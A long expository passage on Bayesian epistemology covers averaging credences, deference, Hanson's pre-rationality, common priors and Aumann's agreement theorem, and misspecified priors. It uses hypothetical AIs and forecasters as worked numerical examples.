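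Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, object that an average can never be more extreme than the most extreme credence in it. This rules out what they call synergy, where people's credences support one another. The two independent forecasters who both said 0.8 should have raised Ann's credence to about 0.94, but averaging would leave it at 0.8 at most.

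The result of averaging also depends on whether it happens before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to take the simple average of their credences that the coin is weighted.

| Evidence | Average first, then condition | Condition first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| One toss, heads | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 10 tosses, 8 heads | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The two orders disagree because the weights stay equal in the second column even though Ann predicted the heads better than Ben did. Her prior gave eight heads in ten tosses a probability of 0.173, and his gave it 0.070. If they shift the weights in proportion to those probabilities, to 0.71 for Ann and 0.29 for Ben, averaging after the tosses also gives 0.75. The weights have to work like credences about whom to believe, as τ does in Noor and Yang's model. A geometric average, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, gives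 the same result in either order when everyone agrees on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, but it still can't produce synergy.

There is a deeper conflict between averaging and deference. Suppose Ann defers to each of two forecasters when she hears that forecaster alone, and plans to average their credences, R₁ and R₂, if she hears both. She gives them positive weights a and 1 − a. After hearing only the first, her credence in rain is R₁. It must also equal the average she expects to reach once she hears the second, so

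$$R_1=a\,R_1+(1-a)\,E(R_2\mid R_1),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E(R_2\mid R_1)=R_1$$

The same reasoning with the forecasters swapped gives E(R₁ | R₂) = R₂. R₁R₂, R₁² and R₂² therefore all have the same expected value, so the expected value of (R₁ − R₂)² is zero. Ann must be certain that the two forecasters will always agree, which leaves her nothing to average. Putting some weight on her own starting credence doesn't help. *Testimony as evidence* defends averaging against earlier doubts that it fits with Bayesian updating, though its subtitle is "more problems for linear pooling".

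Averaging is still useful. With two independent forecasters, each of whom will say 0.8 or 0.2, Ann expects a loss of 0.160 if she copies one of them, 0.131 if she averages the two, and 0.118 if she conditions on both. If she can't do the full calculation, she can reasonably use the average. But she shouldn't commit to equal weights permanently, because she will learn from the evidence which forecaster deserves more weight.

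### When the other prior is known in full

So far Ann hasn't known what she would be adopting. Suppose now that she knows Ben's prior in full, and consider whether she could trust it over her own. Let q be Ben's prior credence in some claim X. Since Ann is certain of q, supposing that Ben's credence is q tells her nothing new. If she also satisfies the deference principle, then

$$P_{\text{Ann}}(X)=P_{\text{Ann}}(X\mid \text{Ben's prior credence in } X \text{ is } q)=q$$

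The same holds for every claim, so an agent can defer to a prior it knows only if it already shares that prior. Ann's prior differs from Ben's, so she can't defer to his.

Total trust is weaker than deference, but Ann still can't totally trust Ben if she already knows that his estimate of some quantity is higher than hers. Applying the same condition to the negative of the quantity shows that the same is true if she knows his estimate is lower. She can't even regard the two priors as equally accurate, because the accuracy argument does apply to a fixed prior like Ben's.

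Ann can still learn from Ben, without adopting his prior, if he has seen evidence that she hasn't. Suppose he has watched ten tosses and tells her that his credence is now 0.43. Since she knows that he started at 0.1, she can infer that the tosses multiplied his odds by nearly seven. Multiplying her own odds by the same factor raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.87. Hearing his credence makes her more confident that the coin is weighted, even though his is lower than her original 0.5.

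Before Ben reports, Ann expects a squared error of 0.25 if she ignores him, 0.19 if she copies his credence and 0.11 if she hears it and corrects for his prior. So she would rather copy Ben than stay uninformed, even though she thinks his prior is wrong. But she wouldn't let him handle all her bets. Suppose a bet cost 0.2 and paid 1 if the coin was weighted. Ben would refuse it unless he had seen at least eight heads, so Ann would expect to do about 0.03 worse by leaving the choice to him than by taking the bet without his report.

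Ann may also decide in hindsight that someone else had a better prior. After seeing one head, her credence in "weighted" is 0.62. She therefore expects any prior between 0.50 and 0.73 to have been more accurate than her own, and a prior of exactly 0.73 to have been equally accurate. But this gives her no reason to adopt such a prior now. If she replaced her prior of 0.5 with 0.62 and then conditioned on the head she has already seen, she would reach 0.72, but she would have counted the same toss twice. Someone who started at 0.73 would have moved to 0.81 after the head, which Ann expects to be less accurate than her own 0.62.

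A fairer comparison updates both priors on the same evidence. Ann can then approve of a prior whose only difference from hers is that it gave the first toss a higher probability of landing heads. Once the toss has landed heads, the two assign the same probabilities to everything that remains, so she gains nothing by switching. If they still differ after the same update, she must again think hers is better.

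The derivation assumes that Ann knows what probability Ben's prior assigns to every claim, and she could have a copy of the prior without knowing this. For example, she might have a long description of a weather model but be unable to work out what probability it gives to rain tomorrow. She can still trust whatever probability the model gives, as she trusts the card in the envelope, without knowing the value. An agent with unlimited powers of calculation couldn't trust the model in this way, because it would know the value as soon as it had the description.

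Ann can also trust a prior she doesn't know. Suppose a stranger, Eve, has an opinion about the coin but has seen no tosses. Ann can expect Eve's prior to be as accurate as her own without expecting it to be the same. By the covariance formula, any distance she expects between their credences must then be offset by a tendency for Eve's credence that the coin is weighted to be higher if it is weighted than if it is fair. Eve's credence needn't average out to Ann's. If Ann thought Eve's credence would be 1 for a weighted coin and 0.71 for a fair one, she would expect the same loss of 0.25 from Eve's credence as from her own, although Eve's would average 0.85.

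But Eve has seen no tosses, so Ann needs to explain how Eve's prior could lean towards the truth, and that depends on where the prior came from. Hanson (2006) points out in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that standard models of belief cannot represent an agent's uncertainty about where a prior came from, because they treat everyone's prior as common knowledge.

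## Does learning where a prior came from give a reason to change it?

In the models Hanson has in mind, each possible state of the world settles every question of interest, and each agent has a prior that gives every state a probability. An agent has the same prior in every state, though what it learns can vary. If a model includes Ann and Eve, their priors are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's prior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. In such a model, Ann can't wonder whether Eve got her prior from her mother, or whether her own prior would be different if she had grown up elsewhere.

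A prior's origin seems relevant to whether it deserves any trust. In an example Hanson borrows from William Talbott, you firmly believe that fleas sing, then learn that the belief came from an experiment that altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson imagines that someone stuck a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and changed your prior at random. You would probably want to undo the change. But if the probe replaced your whole prior, the new one might give you no reason to undo the change. Hanson proposes a condition under which a prior's origin can still count against it.

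### Beliefs about one's own prior

Hanson builds a larger model in which each state pairs an ordinary state of the world with a list of who has which prior. With one coin toss and one agent that might have either of two priors, there are four pairs. A pre-prior, written q, gives each pair a probability, so it can express beliefs about how people get their priors, such as the belief that humans would have evolved to be more pessimistic in a harsher environment.

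Nobody starts out with a pre-prior. An agent that knows its own prior assigns zero probability to having a different one, so it can't use conditioning to work out what it thinks about that case. Hanson therefore gives the pre-prior to an imaginary "pre-agent", who doesn't yet know which priors people will get but otherwise agrees with the real agent as far as possible.

Hanson calls the required agreement pre-rationality. For agent i, any event E in the ordinary world and any list of priors p₁ to p_N that the agents might have,

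$$q_i(E\mid p_1,\dots,p_N)=p_i(E)$$

If the pre-agent learned which priors everyone had received, its credence in E should equal the probability that agent i's prior gives E. Agent i's prior then looks like the result of updating the pre-prior on that assignment of priors. Hanson doesn't require different people to have the same pre-prior.

Two theorems follow because only agent i's own prior appears on the right-hand side. Suppose the pre-agent learns p_i but not the prior of some other agent j. Its credence in E is then an average over the priors j might have:

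$$q_i(E\mid p_i)=\sum_{p_j}q_i(E\mid p_i,p_j)\,q_i(p_j\mid p_i)=p_i(E)\sum_{p_j}q_i(p_j\mid p_i)=p_i(E)$$

So the pre-agent's credence in E, given that its prior will be p_i, is p_i(E). This is the deference principle, with the agent's own future prior as the expert. Once the pre-agent knows p_i, also learning the other agent's prior, p_j, doesn't change its credence in E.

It follows that once a pre-rational Ann takes her own prior into account, she can't think that Eve, the stranger who has seen no tosses, has a prior that leans towards the truth about the coin. She must therefore expect Eve's prior to be less accurate than hers, unless she is certain that the two agree.

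Suppose agent i has prior P and agent j has prior P′. By the pre-rationality condition, i's pre-agent gives E a credence of P(E) conditional on this assignment of priors, and P′(E) conditional on the swapped assignment. If the pre-agent thinks that E has no influence on which agent gets which prior, then by Bayes' rule it considers E equally likely under both assignments, so P(E) = P′(E). People who disagree about E therefore can't be pre-rational while also thinking that their priors would have been just as likely to be swapped whether or not E is true.

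### Two astronomers and an optimism gene

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have seen the same data and still disagree about whether the universe is open (and infinite) or closed (and finite). Suppose Iris gives "open" a credence of 0.8 and Leo gives it 0.3. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the only alternative was for them to have each other's priors, and that each pre-agent thinks the actual and swapped assignments equally likely. Pre-rationality then determines what each astronomer must believe about how nature assigned the priors.

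| | Chance of the actual assignment if the universe is open | If it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| According to Iris's pre-prior | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| According to Leo's pre-prior | 0.27 | 0.78 |

Iris must believe that, in an open universe, she would probably have ended up as the one who favours an open universe. Leo must believe the same about himself and a closed universe. So they disagree about how people get their priors as well as about the universe, and each thinks that the process worked in their favour.

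It is hard to find a process that would work this way. Suppose one gene makes people optimistic or pessimistic. You had an equal chance of inheriting the optimistic version from your mother or the pessimistic version from your father, and your sister had the same chances in a separate draw. Under Mendel's rules, you were no more likely to get the optimistic version when optimism was warranted, and your sister's version is as good a guide to the world as yours. If you accept all this and your prior still depends on which version you got, you aren't pre-rational.

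People learn about Mendel during their lives, so a pre-agent would know nothing about genetics. Hanson handles this by adding the background information, B, to both sides of the condition, which becomes q(E | priors, B) = p(E | B), and the theorems still hold. Hanson also allows that a prior might depend on attitudes the whole species shares, since these couldn't explain why two humans differ. Culture doesn't justify different priors any better than genes do. If children copy the adults around them, we have little reason to think that some children are better at choosing which adults to copy. Some children may extract more information from what they see, but the model counts that as a difference in information, not in priors.

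### The argument for common priors

If Iris and Leo had the same pre-prior, both their priors would equal q(E | the priors they actually have), so they would have the same prior. Their pre-priors can differ in some respects, as long as both accept that the size of the universe had no influence on who got which prior. A pre-rational agent must therefore either share other people's priors or believe, as Hanson puts it in the later post, that "my prior had special origins".

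Much of economics and game theory assumes that people have a common prior. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in some claim are common knowledge, then those credences are equal, even if they are based on quite different evidence. Let K be the conjunction of everything that is common knowledge between the two people, and call one of them Ann. Ann would have the same credence, a, whatever she might have observed within K, because otherwise her credence wouldn't be common knowledge. The prior probability of the claim given K is an average of the credences she might have had, so it is also a. By the same reasoning, it equals the other person's credence, b, so a = b.

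Aumann illustrates this with two people who start by thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each privately tosses it once. One sees heads and has a credence of 2/3 that the next toss will land heads, while the other sees tails and has a credence of 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and they both move to 1/2. If neither knew how many times the other had tossed the coin, they could infer less from each other's numbers and might need several rounds of announcements, but they would still end up agreeing.

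Hanson draws a practical consequence from results like these. If you and a colleague are Bayesians with a common prior, and you tell her that you expect her estimate next week to be higher than yours, she will take the warning into account, and you can no longer expect that. Yet people often expect to keep disagreeing. Whether that makes them irrational depends largely on whether rational people must share a prior.

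John Harsanyi thought rational people must share a prior, because people with exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann notes that his agreement theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, though they might also suspect each other of systematic errors. Stephen Morris later argued more forcefully that reasonable people seem to disagree in public all the time, so an assumption that rules this out must be missing something important. Lederman replies in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that the theorem requires more than a shared prior. For example, it must also be common knowledge which prior people share and that everyone updates by conditioning. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's credences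 but still disagree, because one of these further assumptions fails.

In Leonard Savage's theory of choice, an agent's probabilities and utilities both come from its preferences. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, also asks why economists accept that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, reports Morris's view that most defences of common priors are pragmatic. One is that, without common priors, economists could explain anything by giving each person whatever prior suited the explanation. Hellman's *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues that this fear is exaggerated.

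In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Faruk Gul questions whether a common prior means anything. Gul considers two readings. On the first, the prior describes what people believed at a real earlier time, before they received any private information, but Bayesianism doesn't require them to have agreed then. On the second, the model describes only what people believe now, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs, and the prior is just part of the notation. Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, and showed that common priors follow if people with the same information always have the same probabilities. Hédoin objects that this premise already amounts to the common prior assumption. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, respond to the worry differently, by characterising versions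 of the assumption in situations that have no earlier stage.

Hanson's argument avoids Hédoin's objection because it doesn't assume that people with the same information agree. It requires only that each agent's own beliefs fit together. But a version of Gul's objection still applies. A pre-agent is even more hypothetical than Gul's earlier stage, so Leo might reasonably ask why he should care what it would have believed. Abram Demski raises this problem in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. The agent has no pre-prior, so it's unclear why a rule about pre-priors should matter to it. However, people find Hanson's argument relevant to their own beliefs, even though they don't have pre-priors either.

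### A prior chosen by a coin toss

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, tested pre-rationality with the example of an AI that has a prior about a coin toss, A. The programmer first tosses another coin, B, to choose that prior. The AI gets an optimistic prior, which gives heads on A a probability of 0.6, if B lands heads, and a pessimistic prior, which gives it 0.4, if B lands tails. The two tosses are independent.

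Suppose B lands heads and the programmer tells the AI the whole story. The AI's natural pre-prior gives each prior a probability of 0.5 and gives heads on A a probability of 0.6, so the probability of getting the optimistic prior and heads on A is 0.3. Pre-rationality requires

$$q(A\text{ heads}\mid\text{optimistic prior})=0.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad q(A\text{ heads}\mid\text{pessimistic prior})=0.4$$

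The first equation holds, because 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The second fails, because the AI thinks A has a 0.6 chance of landing heads however B lands. Changing the pre-prior can't fix this while the tosses remain independent, because A's chance of landing heads would have to be both 0.6 and 0.4. The AI could satisfy both equations if it believed that the tosses were linked, so that B had been more likely to land heads if A was going to, but the programmer insists that they aren't.

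In the discussion that followed, Hanson suggested that an agent with a reasonable pre-prior should change its prior to whatever the pre-rationality condition says it should be. Dai answered that this wouldn't change the optimistic AI's prior, because its pre-prior and prior both give heads on A a probability of 0.6. The mismatch occurs only if B landed tails, which it didn't. If the AI had a pre-prior that gave A an even chance, following Hanson's advice would change its probability to 0.5. But pre-rationality doesn't require the AI to use that pre-prior, and the AI judges 0.6 to be more accurate.

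Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, offered a less symmetrical case. A lottery with three-digit tickets distributes kits for building AIs. Rational Riana wins one and builds an AI that gives every lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If the draw had gone differently, Superstitious Sally would have won the kit and built an AI that gave her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. Riana's AI knows all this, and it seems entirely reasonable for it to think that Sally's AI would have been wrong.

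Hanson answered that someone who reasonably believes "a crazy programmer would have given me crazy beliefs" is not pre-rational as the paper defines it. This makes the condition hard to accept. To be pre-rational, Riana's AI would have to believe that if Sally had built it, her next ticket really would have had a 1 in 10 chance. Hanson explained that the paper was meant to challenge a narrower idea, that people who agree that none of them is crazy could still reasonably have different priors. Perhaps the condition should apply only to priors the agent considers sane. But then the optimistic AI could dismiss the pessimistic prior as crazy, like Sally's, and keep its own.

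If we weakened the condition so that the pre-prior had to match only the priors people actually have, Riana's AI and the optimistic AI would both satisfy it. So would Iris, who could say that if she and Leo had received each other's priors, the universe would still have had an 80% chance of being open, and she would have been mistaken. But the result about swapped priors applies the condition to both the actual and the swapped assignments, so neither that result nor the argument for common priors holds under the weaker condition. The argument therefore depends on requiring an agent to defer to priors it might have had but doesn't.

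### Saying that one was lucky

If Iris believes that the universe is probably open and that she might easily have believed otherwise, she is in effect saying that she was lucky. *Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) defends this reply in some cases. In one of its examples, which comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, a scholar tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford, goes to Oxford, and comes to accept the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones. He then learns that at Harvard he would have rejected the distinction on the same evidence.

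Elga thinks that whether the scholar should become less confident depends on how Oxford influenced him. If both universities teach the same standards of reasoning, but students are too easily impressed by the local experts, the scholar has probably broken his own standards and should be less confident. Elga compares him to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel and then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs judgment without warning. She should doubt the calculation even if she did it perfectly. But if the universities teach different standards, and their students apply them flawlessly, Elga thinks the coin toss gives the scholar no special reason for doubt.

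One objection is that at most one of the universities can be right, so the scholar had at least a 50% chance of ending up with an unjustified view, and he has no independent reason to think he was lucky. Elga replies that this is no worse than an old sceptical worry. Some sets of beliefs are coherent and seem fine to the people who hold them but are unjustified, and none of us has an independent reason to think ours is different. Both arguments rely on the inference from having no independent reason to having no good reason. If that inference fails in the sceptic's argument, it also fails here, and the coin toss only makes the worry more vivid.

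Elga also argues that if nobody could reasonably stand by a judgment while believing that a coin toss determined it, then nobody could reasonably learn that a coin toss had determined their judgments. Suppose Jill's parents tossed a coin when she was an infant to decide whether she or her twin brother would get a treatment that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive. They show her a video of the toss and a newspaper report about it. She should believe this evidence, even though the treatment still affects her considered opinion about God, so she must be able to reasonably hold that opinion while believing that the toss influenced it.

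Dai's optimistic AI has made no mistake in applying its own standard, so on Elga's view it can keep its credence of 0.6 and consider itself lucky. But the pessimistic AI could say the same about 0.4. Schechter, in a response to Elga, describes the opposing intuition that a belief that depends on an irrelevant factor doesn't reflect the evidence alone, so we shouldn't hold it as strongly. Katia Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences*, says that discovering such a factor is disturbing because we like to think our beliefs come from evidence and arguments, not from where we were born or which school we went to.

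A causal explanation of a belief doesn't always undermine it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that Tom's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory both explains and supports your belief. White also considers explanations that give no such support. Learning one should reduce your confidence if you had been treating your own belief as evidence, because the explanation shows that the belief was no guide to the truth. But people don't usually reason from "I believe this" to "so it is probably true". Dai's AI doesn't treat its prior as evidence about toss A either, so learning that the prior came from an unconnected toss doesn't take away anything it was relying on.

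Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains why even the hypoxia case is awkward for a Bayesian. Before take-off, the pilot thinks that certain dial readings would make it very likely that she has enough fuel, whatever the state of her brain during the flight. So if she later conditions on both the readings and the news about hypoxia, she will stay confident. Most people think she should become less confident, but it is hard to get that answer from conditioning.

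Faulty eyesight is much easier to handle. Suppose you are 80% confident that a wall is red. You look at it, it seems red, and your confidence rises. You then learn that in this light you identify red walls correctly only half the time. If your prior credence is p and your eyes are right with probability r, then your credence after seeing red should be

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)(1-r)}$$

which equals p when r is 0.5. You go back to 80%, as if you had never looked. Schoenfield calls it instrumentalism to treat our reasoning this way, as an instrument whose readings may be unreliable. It works well for eyesight, but Schoenfield argues that it can't coherently support the pilot's loss of confidence if what she has come to doubt is what it is rational to believe on her evidence.

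With Hanson's pre-prior, an agent treats its prior like an instrument reading. If the reading is no better than chance, the agent should return to what it believed before taking it. With eyesight, you know what you believed before you looked at the wall, but Dai's AI had no beliefs before it had its prior. It has to construct an earlier credence about toss A using only the beliefs it has now.

### Striking a deal with the other outcome

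Dai mainly complained that Hanson defined pre-rationality without explaining how to become pre-rational. Expected utility theory has the same gap, since it includes no guidance for people whose preferences can't be represented by probabilities and utilities. Hanson replied that complete procedures for becoming rational are too hard to find all at once, but that it is still worth collecting conditions for rationality one at a time. Demski doesn't think Dai was asking for a complete procedure. Dai's AI already obeys the laws of probability and maximises expected utility, so we can reasonably ask whether anything would motivate it to become pre-rational as well. Demski compares this to game theory, where John Nash defined an equilibrium and others later asked how players could reach one.

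In a second post, Dai used Vladimir Nesov's idea of trade between possible worlds to suggest that the two possible AIs might strike a deal. The optimistic AI can't communicate with the pessimistic AI it would have been if B had landed tails. But the two are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would too. The optimistic AI can then compare the expected squared-error losses, using its own 0.6 for toss A in both cases.

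| | If B landed heads | If B landed tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each AI keeps its prior | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Both move to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the optimistic AI, moving to 0.5 raises the loss by 0.01 in the actual case but lowers it by 0.03 in the other. The pessimistic AI would get the same figures with the cases reversed. This symmetry also explains why they would settle on 0.5. If the optimistic AI moved only to 0.55, it should expect its counterpart to move to 0.45, and the average loss would be 0.2525.

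The deal appeals only to an AI that still cares about what would have happened if B had landed tails. An ordinary Bayesian that has learned that B landed heads gives that case no weight, so it expects to lose 0.01 and gain nothing. An updateless agent, which chooses by its original prior without first conditioning on what it has observed, would take the deal. Dai points out that such an agent wouldn't literally change its prior. It would act as the deal requires because its original beliefs and aims already favour doing so. Even then, the optimistic AI would still think that heads on A was 60% likely, so it would be endorsing the move to 0.5 for its effects, not because it thought 0.5 was the right probability.

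### Would the argument apply to values too?

Dai's second post also raises a possibly absurd consequence of pre-rationality. If we should reason as though we had learned our priors as information, perhaps we should also act as though we had learned our values that way. Learning something new doesn't normally change what a person ultimately wants, so every version of you that your parents might have had should want the same things. Dai thought this seemed to count against pre-rationality, unless there was a reason to apply it to priors but not values. One commenter was willing to accept something like the conclusion.

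Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world and values are about you. If you change while the world stays the same, your beliefs about the world shouldn't change, but your values reasonably might. Demski agrees with the intuition. If you discover that you and someone else have different beliefs only because of genetic chance, averaging them seems reasonable, but averaging your values seems less so. Demski also notes that the line between beliefs and values is somewhat fuzzy.

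Part of the difficulty is that choices alone don't distinguish beliefs from values. Suppose one AI gives heads a probability of 0.6 and values a dollar equally however the coin lands. Another gives heads a probability of 0.5 but values a dollar at 1.2 if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. Multiplying probability by value gives both AIs 0.6 for a dollar on heads and 0.4 for a dollar on tails, so they will accept the same bets. Hanson acknowledges in a later post that we could rescale everyone's probabilities in this way to create a common prior, but points out that thinking an event unlikely is different from caring less about what happens if it occurs. That distinction fits people, but for an AI that we know only through its choices, it may be unclear whether we should ask it to correct a biased belief or leave it with an unusual preference.

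### Priors from a roll of the dice

One of Demski's commenters tested the case for averaging with an example in which chance sets everyone's priors. At birth, each person rolls a six-sided die for each of many propositions and sets their prior credence in it to the number rolled divided by ten. The average credence is 0.35. The commenter asked why anyone should think 0.35 was better than the credence they had rolled. Demski answered that averaging reduces variance without changing bias, which lowers the expected squared error.

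Since the rolls have nothing to do with the truth, an outsider expects a rolled credence Q to lose

$$E[(Q-X)^2]=E[(0.35-X)^2]+\mathrm{Var}(Q)$$

The variance of Q is about 0.029, so replacing the rolled numbers with 0.35 lowers the usual squared-error penalty by that amount per proposition on average, whichever propositions are true. But someone who rolled a six has a credence of 0.6 and judges the change by that credence, so she expects moving to 0.35 to raise her penalty by (0.6 − 0.35)², or 0.0625. Nobody in this population would expect the change to lower their own penalty.

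| Roll | Prior credence | Extra loss expected from moving to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 6 | 0.1 or 0.6 | 0.0625 |
| 2 or 5 | 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.0225 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.3 or 0.4 | 0.0025 |

The average of these expected losses is also 0.029. The outsider and the people with the priors are measuring the same spread around 0.35, but the outsider treats as error what they treat as knowledge.

The outsider's argument doesn't favour 0.35 in particular, because any fixed number would remove the variance. If 90% of the propositions are true, switching from the rolled credences to 0.35 reduces the expected loss only from 0.42 to 0.39, while a credence of 0.5 in everything would reduce it to 0.25. Similarly, Hanson's condition rules out letting toss B affect the credence of Dai's AI in toss A, but it doesn't determine what that credence should be. The AI with the drunk programmer in *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*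 could set its optimism to 0, the midpoint of its scale, but the programmer chose the scale, and the midpoint may not be a sensible outlook.

Another commenter gave a better reason for moving towards the average of one's species. If human intuitions about a topic are any good, it is presumably because evolution favoured people with accurate ones. Everyone shares that source of accuracy, so averaging would preserve it and remove individual noise. This argument doesn't apply to the dice, which have no connection with the truth, and it applies only weakly to topics that made no difference to survival. As the first commenter pointed out, the average of the whole species also includes toddlers, so an educated adult might reasonably prefer the average of a smaller group.

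Demski notes Yudkowsky's objection that this kind of averaging doesn't necessarily help under every measure of error. Averaging is guaranteed not to hurt when the measure is convex, like squared error. A measure is convex, roughly, if large errors count disproportionately more than small ones. Demski thinks most measures we would care about in practice are convex, and concludes that averaging your beliefs with other people's is better than doing nothing but worse than a proper Bayesian update.

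A track record would be more useful than either argument. The person who rolled sixes could check a hundred propositions to which she gave 0.6, and if only 35 were true, she would have evidence that her credences were too high. One commenter thought learning about an optimism gene should work the same way, and that someone who had already corrected for poor results should make no further change. But learning about the gene tells her only that her estimates are higher than other people's. If nobody can test them, she doesn't know whether hers are too high or everyone else's are too low. Even with a track record, she will correct her other credences only if her prior allows for a common cause of her errors. If the propositions are independent under her prior, she will attribute the 65 false ones to bad luck and still give 0.6 to the next.

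### A prior that allows for accidents

Demski's robot, whose beliefs cosmic rays occasionally alter, can do better because its designer anticipated the problem. Suppose the designer tests a valve and stores the chance that it will stick, either 0.8 or 0.2, in one of the robot's memory cells. A cosmic ray would replace the stored number with 0.8 or 0.2 at random. The robot thinks both numbers were equally likely to begin with, and that there is a 1% chance a ray has hit the cell. If it finds 0.8 there, its credence that the valve will stick should be 0.797. If it then learns that a ray hit the cell, its credence should go back to 0.5.

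Demski sees this as a case of becoming pre-rational, with "a cosmic ray hit this memory cell" as Hanson's background information B. It is also ordinary conditioning. The stored number is evidence, like the forecaster's card that might have come from a spinner, and the robot's prior, which includes its beliefs about rays and memory cells, stays the same throughout. The robot can return to 0.5 because it had a credence about the valve that didn't depend on the number in the cell. Dai's AI has no such independent credence. If the programmer had given it a wider prior, under which 0.6 was a setting that might or might not reflect something about toss A, learning about toss B would have led it to disregard the setting.

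Demski would like to restate pre-rationality along these lines, without pre-priors, as a requirement on the probabilities an agent's own prior assigns given facts about its origins. An agent that met such a requirement would correct its beliefs when it learned about a gene, a drunk programmer or a coin toss, and it would approve of the correction in advance. But the robot can repair its prior only if the damage isn't too severe. If a ray struck the part of the prior that deals with rays, or if the designer had never thought of rays, the robot would accept the altered number.

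## What if the prior leaves out the truth?

If the designer never thought of cosmic rays, the robot's prior is misspecified, meaning that it gives no probability to the true explanation of what the robot finds in its memory. Conditioning can't repair this because a credence that starts at zero, like Cara's credence in a weighted coin, stays at zero whatever the evidence. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that, for an agent that only conditions, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

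### Growing sure of the wrong hypothesis

Ann's prior allows for a fair coin and for one that lands heads 80% of the time. Suppose her coin is neither.

| True chance of heads | Heads in 100 tosses | Ann's credence in "weighted" | Her credence in heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 0.996 | 0.80 |

In both cases she ends up almost certain of something false, and more tosses would make her more certain. Which hypothesis wins depends on a measure of distance called relative entropy. If the true chance of heads is q and a hypothesis says it is h, the distance is

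$$D(q,h)=q\ln\frac{q}{h}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-h}$$

When q is 0.6, D is 0.020 for "fair" and 0.105 for "weighted". Each toss therefore lowers the logarithm of the odds on "weighted" by the difference, 0.085, on average. Over 100 tosses the odds shrink by a factor of about 4,700. Gelman and Shalizi describe the general result that an agent with a misspecified prior tends to concentrate its credence on whichever of its hypotheses is closest to the truth. This result goes back to work by Robert Berk in the 1960s.

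The closest hypothesis by this measure may not make the best predictions by another. Ann will settle on "fair" if the true chance of heads is below about 0.661, but if it is 0.655, "weighted" would give her a slightly lower squared-error loss. An agent may also never settle on one hypothesis. In *Radical Probabilism*, Abram Demski describes an agent that watches a fair coin but considers only two opposite biases. If these are heads chances of 1/3 and 2/3, the agent's credence in each returns to 0.5 whenever heads and tails are level, which will happen infinitely often. Each time, the next toss moves one credence to 1/3 and the other to 2/3.

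Ann has no reason to suspect any of this. She is certain that her coin is either fair or weighted, so she is also certain that she will learn which after enough tosses. Gelman and Shalizi point out that a misspecified agent continues to believe the theorems that guarantee convergence on the truth, because it assigns zero probability to the data that would make them fail.

### Checking a model from outside

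Statisticians deal with misspecification routinely, because they seldom believe their models. Gelman and Shalizi say that every model now in use in social science is false, and that enough data would lead an analyst to reject any of them. Following George Box and others, they recommend a check that doesn't rely on the model being true. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate data sets the same size as the real one, and looks for ways the real data stand out from the simulated data.

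Ann tosses the coin with a mechanism that makes it alternate between heads and tails. After 100 tosses she is almost certain that it is fair. But a fair coin would usually switch between heads and tails 40 to 60 times, and hers has switched 99 times, so she can see that something is wrong even without another hypothesis in mind. If she had checked only the number of heads, she would have found exactly 50 and noticed nothing, because a check catches only the kinds of misfit that someone thinks to measure.

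In one of Gelman and Shalizi's examples, researchers modelling US elections first assumed that income had the same effect on votes in every state. Graphs showed that the model didn't fit, so they let the effect vary. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

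Gelman and Shalizi compare the conditioning procedure to an agent working for a principal, the scientist. The agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly right, but the scientist isn't. When the scientist replaces the model, nobody has to endorse a change to their own prior, because the scientist is replacing a tool. The agent would have advised against the replacement, based on its own probabilities. An agent without a scientist would have to check the model itself, and its prior gives it no reason to act on the result.

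In *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?*, Deborah Mayo discusses several prominent statisticians who allowed changing a prior after seeing the data. I. J. Good wanted statisticians to imagine every possible result in advance and choose a prior they could accept in each case, but he conceded that they might still have to change it once they saw the data. Dennis Lindley said he would modify a prior that led to an unacceptable conclusion. David Cox saw nothing inconsistent in doing so, but warned that people can make very surprising effects seem plausible after the fact. Mayo worries about using the same data twice, and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland compares picking a prior to get a desired answer with trying analyses until one is statistically significant.

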